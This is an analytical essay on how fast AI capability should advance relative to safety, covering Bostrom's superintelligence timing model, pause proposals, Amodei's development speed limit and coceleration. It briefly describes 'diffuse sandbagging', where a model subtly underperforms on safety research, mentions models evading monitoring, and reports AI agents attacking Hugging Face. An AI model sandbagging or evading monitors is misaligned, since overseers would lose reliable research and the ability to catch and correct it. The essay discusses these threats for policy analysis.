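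Capability and safety research may also differ in how much of the work people can hand over to AI. Suppose that, in both fields, AI does the tasks it is given ten times as fast as a person. If people can hand over 90 percent of capability research and 50 percent of safety research, capability research becomes 5.3 times as fast and safety research only 1.8 times as fast. With infinitely fast AI, the figures would be 10 and 2. Safety research falls behind in this example only because people can hand over less of it.

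Such a difference is plausible because progress in capability is easier to measure than progress in safety. In a summary of Pachocki's post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak says that better models have a lower value of a certain number, the loss, that clever ideas can lower it, and that better models are better at having clever ideas. An AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that reduce the loss. Safety researchers have no equivalent number for whether a model would betray its users if it had a real chance to. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) adds that some alignment research is conceptual, so even human experts may disagree about whether a result is any good.

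An AI model that does research may be untrustworthy. One threat that Anthropic assesses is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. A supervisor would notice if capability research stalled, because the loss would stop falling, but might mistake subtly bad safety research for success.

AI may supply plenty of protective work that is easy to check, such as mathematical proofs and repairs to faulty software. For other protective work, the forecast in OpenAI's post is sobering, particularly because Pachocki, who made it, is chief scientist of a company that profits from speed. He thinks AI could conceivably bring a great many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough for developers to move as quickly as the pretraining advances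 would allow.

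## Speeding up, slowing down, or advancing safety and capability together

Whether speeding up or slowing down technology makes a society safer depends on how much its protections speed up or slow down too. Suppose people will learn to make a deadly new virus in ten years, a vaccine against it will be ready in fifteen, and each year in between carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. People will be exposed for five years, at a total risk of about 5 percent. If all research ran twice as fast, they would be exposed for only two and a half years. If the vaccine alone came five years sooner, they wouldn't be exposed at all. But if the vaccine took fifteen years regardless, doubling the speed of other research would leave people exposed for ten years. In that case, delaying the virus by five years would prevent the exposure.

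Each of the main positions on the pace of technology is right in some version of this example.

### The case for going faster

The investor Marc Andreessen gave the accelerationist position its best-known statement in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Combined with the growth models, it leads to this argument:

1. More technology can solve any material problem, including the problems that technology caused. The history of airliners fits this premise, and so does the model of a firm whose buyers feel most of the harm.
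2. Delay kills people. Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and a model by Nick Bostrom weighs those lives against the risk of catastrophe.
3. Waiting is dangerous too, because a society that stands still keeps running the risks of the technology it already has. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about state risk.
4. People should therefore develop technology as fast as they can.

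The third premise supports the conclusion only if protection speeds up too. It does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, largely because growth leads to stricter regulation. Andreessen's manifesto, by contrast, lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names for what it describes as a long campaign against technology. Someone who relies on the growth model cannot consistently oppose the restrictions that make risk start to fall in that model.

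Nielsen compares accelerationists who deny existential risk to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as if nothing were wrong. Yet he gives some of the best evidence for their side. As a boy he worried about acid rain, the ozone hole, overpopulation and peak oil, which many of his teachers thought might kill hundreds of millions of people. Most of those predictions failed. He now sees some hubris in pessimism, because it is easy to confuse "my friends and I know of no solution" with "there is no solution".

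That record is a reason to be more cautious about predicting disaster. But it also supports holding back particular technologies, because people solved the ozone problem by restricting a product. And it includes only dangers that people survived.

### How long to wait for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. His analysis covers only the interests of people alive now.

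In its simplest model, people either build superintelligence at once or never build it. They have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let p be the probability that it kills everyone immediately. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

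The choice is less stark if people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the annual death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The starting risk doesn't appear in this expression. It affects only how long people have to wait to reach the threshold.

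| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety research works at a moderate pace. If research works quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly works, waiting achieves little and people die in the meantime, so it is better to accept a very high risk.

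How long to wait also depends on what people value. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of it each year, the nine-year wait grows to 11 years when people discount the future by 3 percent a year, because the centuries they might gain then count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to just under seven years. People of different ages should disagree too. By the same formula, without discounting, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to wait about four months, and someone who expects to live sixty more, nearly 13 years.

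Bostrom then allows the speed of safety research to change. Researchers have to study weaker systems until they can build superintelligence. Once they have it, they can examine it directly and use it to help with the research, so progress should be very fast for a few months and then slow down. Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, and research cuts it by half in the first year but by only 10 percent a year after that. People should wait one year, which brings the risk to 10 percent, and then launch, because further waiting would gain too little. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

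In a further version, researchers test the system as they improve it, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. A system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass four tests out of five on average. Even these weak tests help, because people can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after a run of failures. They need a rule for deciding when to launch based on the test results, instead of a fixed launch date.

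The result changes greatly if future generations count. If the aim is to give humanity the best chance of long-term survival, the hazard rate is the only reason to hurry, because deaths from old age don't threaten humanity. If the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year and a successful launch would remove it for good, people should wait until the launch risk falls to about 0.9 percent, rather than 19 percent. With the risk starting at 50 percent and falling by a tenth each year, that takes 38 years instead of nine.

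Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by almost three decades about when to build it. Bostrom left the longer view for later work, and the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that this work "might never get done". He had already shown in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile on that view.

*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier model, shows how private and shared interests can conflict. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But selfish people who value their own survival should accept much larger risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always make humanity safer. In Bostrom's simplest model, for instance, a technique that cut the risk from 98 to 90 percent would change the selfish choice from "never" to "now".

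Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The label is partly fair, because people in the model who can choose how fast to develop superintelligence often do best to launch it sooner than they otherwise would. But Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The analysis also depends on there being no other route to long life. If ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing by 90 percent, he calculates, people would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten.

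### The case for slowing down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it released a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

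These proposals share most of an argument:

1. Danger is growing faster than people's ability to understand and control it. In the model of the safety response, this happens when the response is too weak.
2. Developers won't slow down enough on their own, because their rivals would overtake them. Most of the race models support this.
3. People would use the extra time to make the technology safer. This fits the examples in which protective work has to happen in sequence, and Gan's model if safety research is productive.
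4. The danger removed would be greater than the danger of waiting. This is more likely when most of the risk is transition risk.
5. Governments should therefore slow or stop development until protection catches up.

The third premise has changed most since 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers was like learning human psychology from bacteria. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he would use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing and better-run operations.

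Like Bostrom's argument about the value of late pauses, Amodei's depends on having the dangerous system, or something close to it, to study. The argument also serves Amodei's interests, since he spent the intervening years building such systems. Still, a pause in 2023 could have given governments time to write laws, even if researchers had learned little about models from it.

A pause can also do harm. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, several of which conflict with each other. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later. It may move research to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. It may become permanent. Computing power may also keep growing during the pause, making progress explosive when development resumes. The list contains no probabilities, so it can't show that pausing is bad on balance. It is more useful for choosing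 between kinds of pause.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a rival catches up. That endpoint also limits how much the pause can improve safety. A developer that is three months ahead can stop for only three months, and in 2026 leads were about that short. A government moratorium can last longer but is harder to end, and an international one needs inspectors whom every country trusts.

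### Setting a pace in late 2026

Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on unchecked progress and then seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

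*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected the idea on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese state media called it an attempt to hold China back. Musk's support had limits. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about models that are dangerous inside the company.

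*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with a speed limit on AI that builds AI, alongside risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators. Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

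The speed limit would be a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make later ones more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A simple example shows why the comparison fits. Suppose each new model takes 12 months of work at today's speed, and each doubles the speed of research once researchers can use it. New models then arrive after 12, 18, 21, 22.5 and 23.25 months, with the gaps shrinking towards zero. If researchers have to wait three months before using each new model, and keep using older ones in the meantime, the models arrive after 12, 19.5, 24, 27 and 28.5 months. The wait doesn't delay the first model, but it delays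 the fifth by more than five months. With a 14-day wait, the fifth model would be only about four weeks late.

Anthropic exempts safety work from its rule, so for two weeks its safety researchers have a better tool than its capability researchers. This exemption should appeal to anyone who wants protection to come first, provided someone checks which work counts as safety.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different limit. Each company would agree not to let its pretraining loss fall below a set level until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but objected to a limit based mainly on loss. As IT之家 summarises his objections, companies could game the measure, and they might respond to a cap on pretraining by relying more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. A limit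 on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan would combine capability tests, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, resident auditors and a waiting period before internal use.

Kaplan's mixture of measures would be harder to game than a single number, but it would also be harder to turn into a rule, because if four measures look safe and one doesn't, someone has to decide whether to stop. That person will be under pressure from everyone who wants to continue.

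Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, asks who would control the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his objection that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from competition. Both dangers are real, but they apply to most regulation of powerful industries, including aviation, and they justify courts and independent inspectors more than they justify having no rule.

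Rivalry with China may be less of an obstacle to slowing down than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely and learn from American models and proven methods. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

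This weakens the claim that one country can't slow down alone. But slowing down alone works only while the leader is well ahead and the follower keeps copying the leader. Chinese developers with less to copy might do more original research, and if a secret model were stolen, that would defeat the purpose of holding it back.

### Putting protection first

Differential technological development avoids the choice of a single speed for everything. In the 2002 paper that introduced the term, which Nielsen quotes, Bostrom recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". His 2019 definition gave special attention to technologies that raise or reduce existential risk. The argument has four premises:

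1. People probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The race models support this.
2. They can still change the order in which technologies arrive.
3. Protection does most good when it arrives before the danger, as in the example of the virus and the vaccine.
4. People can tell early enough which technologies will protect them. The models treat protection as a separate quantity, so they assume this premise and can't support it.

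Nielsen thinks the first premise is too dismissive of bans. An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as locks on a house are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. The second premise has some support from the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and since 2018 the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen suspects that a rival might need well over a decade to match those machines. Most technologies, including viruses, have no such bottleneck, however.

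His main doubt is about the fourth premise. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack could devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter attacks. The missile shield raises the same doubt. Even vaccines could help an attacker, because an army with immunity could spread a disease among people without it, as some invaders supposedly did with smallpox. Bostrom listed some forms of geoengineering, large-scale intervention in the climate, as technologies people shouldn't develop. Others hope geoengineering will limit climate change, while critics warn that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it.

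Fashion may also influence which technologies people consider protective. Bostrom counted superintelligence research as protective in 2002, when nanotechnology was a more common worry. Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree, though he himself has come to think that using superintelligence for protection may be essential.

Mistakes of this kind can do a lot of harm. Suppose a charity can fund a technology that will remove one unit of danger if it is protective and add three if it is offensive. The charity should fund it only if it is more than 75 percent sure the technology is protective. Fire-resistant building materials and better aircraft engineering easily pass that test. Brain implants and climate engineering probably don't, so the policy gives the least guidance on new and powerful technologies, where people need it most. Nielsen recommends repeated assessments by independent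 people and suggests prediction markets might help.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a narrower version called d/acc, in which the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier without giving a central authority more power, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. The limit on central power rules out much of the surveillance that Bostrom's 2002 paper favoured.

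Decentralisation reduces one danger of defensive technology, but it doesn't determine which technologies are defensive. Nielsen describes a speculative device that would sense pathogens around a person and adjust their immune system to fight them. It might end infectious disease, but anyone who took control of it could make people ill, and without a central owner, nobody would be in charge of repairing it quickly. Nielsen adds that the approach assumes the solution to technology's problems is more technology, which moves power towards people who understand technology.

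### Developing both at once

Nielsen defines coceleration as the development of both safety and capabilities, "subject to safety being kept sufficiently well supplied". He calls it a verb form of differential technological development. It needs less sorting, because the condition applies to a society's total protection and not to each invention. The argument runs:

1. The existential risk is considerable, and without an enormous effort the outcome will probably be very bad. This agrees with the case for slowing down.
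2. Non-market safety is systematically undersupplied. The model of public goods supports this, and so do the histories of CFCs and seat belts.
3. Safety and capability both come from ingenuity, so a society can produce more of both. Carlsmith's feedback loops describe how this might work with AI.
4. Too much caution does harm, through lost benefits, stagnation or tyranny. Bostrom's timing model supports the part about lost benefits.
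5. People should therefore greatly increase the supply of safety, especially non-market safety, and keep developing capability as long as that supply is sufficient.

This approach differs from what AI companies already do because it stresses non-market safety. A company that trains a model to behave well and then builds a stronger one has, in a loose sense, developed safety and capability together, but it has supplied only the safety that customers pay for. Such work also speeds up the market, which forces governments to hurry. Nielsen would prefer that progress in governance set the timetable for companies.

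Nielsen presents coceleration as worth developing in detail, but admits that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. He initially wanted to slow down and became more sympathetic to coceleration as he worked on the problem, partly because societies have seldom known in advance how to make a technology safe. They relied on the safety loop instead. That history is reassuring for technologies like refrigerators, but a recipe for ruin might allow no second attempt.

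He sees two broad futures. In the "posthuman world", many new kinds of minds live alongside humans, and people gradually hand over much of their power to machines, which also take over the supply of safety. This world would need a policy of coceleration to survive. In the "precautionary world", people radically slow down superintelligence, synthetic biology and other destabilising technologies, while trying to preserve freedom and abundance.

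Nielsen first favoured the precautionary world. He now sees serious dangers in both worlds and regrets how little work there has been on slowing down in a healthy way. A slower society might stagnate and then fall to ruin anyway, much as a society that stops advancing does in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model. He compares humanity to a motorcyclist approaching a chasm, who would normally brake but may do better to jump if going too fast. He would choose the posthuman world if he were confident that the organisations building it put non-market safety first, but in 2024 he was not confident of this. He works on projects that would help in either world.

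### Whether the condition means anything

Requiring "sufficient" safety means nothing until someone specifies how to judge whether safety is sufficient. Otherwise, an accelerationist and a supporter of a ban could both call themselves cocelerationists. The best reply is that people can define sufficient safety for one danger at a time. OpenAI's proposal already has the right form, since it pairs a level of capability with a level of oversight that must come first. Regulators in other industries set similar conditions, such as requiring an airliner to pass a fatigue test before it carries passengers.

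Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures could show that oversight was falling behind, but not that it was good enough, because a company might watch every action of an agent and still misunderstand what it was doing. They also cover only what happens inside a company, while much non-market safety, such as vaccines, laws and secure software, lies outside it.

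Even with a good definition, tests will be imperfect. Suppose half of all new systems are insufficiently safe, and the tests catch 60 percent of those with no false alarms. About 29 percent of the systems that pass will be insufficiently safe. As Kinniment and colleagues warn, measurement is getting harder. So the rule for doubtful cases matters as much as the threshold. If people proceed whenever they can't tell whether a system is safe enough, coceleration becomes acceleration, and if they stop, it may become a long pause. Nielsen doesn't say which he would choose, but his view that the default outcome is very bad suggests that developers should have to prove their systems safe.

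Someone might also object that coceleration is just a conditional pause with a more appealing name. It does require people to stop or slow down when safety lags. In the earlier example with fifty researchers on each project, the technology was ready after two years and its protection after six, so a society following coceleration would have to hold the technology back for four years. The 2025 statement on superintelligence is also conditional, because it would allow development once scientists agreed that it was safe.

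The policies overlap, but they differ in what people do before the pause. With only ten researchers working on protection, the work would have taken ten years and the pause would have lasted eight. Funding protection early can keep pauses short, but if a society only waits, little may have changed by the end of the pause. Many supporters of a pause also want more safety research, so the disagreement is often about emphasis. It becomes substantial if no protection against some danger is possible, because then the condition for ending the pause is never met and coceleration requires a permanent ban on the technology that creates the danger.

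The most worrying objection is that companies could use coceleration as cover for acceleration. A company can announce that it is advancing safety and capability together, hire a safety team, and never let the safety condition stop its work. Nielsen himself warns of this. In 2024 he wanted a test of whether a company would make real sacrifices for non-market safety, and he doubted that any leading company would pass. He noted that OpenAI had not stayed open or non-profit, and that Anthropic had not kept to its early focus on research over products.

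Later events offer some evidence for both sides. ETV Bharat reports that Amodei called for the industry to slow down in the same period that METR found Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic then postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that no outsider saw the original date, that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume, and that its products kept shipping on schedule. The blog accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company also disclosed a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

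The reply to this objection is to treat a condition as real only if it can set the developer back. The developer has to state the condition before knowing the result, outsiders have to be able to check it and publish what they find, and the developer has to stop work it wanted to do if the condition isn't met. Anthropic's delay partly meets the last requirement and hardly meets the others. Resident evaluators could improve on that if they are free to report what they see. Other slogans can be abused in the same way, since a leading company might also support a pause to keep its rivals behind.

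People who hold these positions rarely state their assumptions in the terms of the earlier models. The table lists the assumptions each argument seems to need.

| Position | Felt share of harm | Safety response | Main type of risk | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | High, or rising quickly as people get richer | At least 1 without special effort | State risk | Protection against the largest dangers falls further behind whenever technology speeds up |
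| Slowing or pausing | Low for the largest dangers | Below 1 at the present speed | Transition risk | Extra time hardly reduces the danger, or development continues elsewhere at the same speed |
| Protection first, including d/acc | Low for the dangers that protective technology addresses | Different for each technology, and open to influence | Both | Experts can't predict which technologies will protect people, or policy can't change the order in which they arrive |
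| Coceleration | Low now, but laws and institutions can raise it | Below 1 now, but at least 1 with much more non-market safety | Both | Well-funded non-market safety still falls behind, or the condition never stops a developer when safety is lacking |
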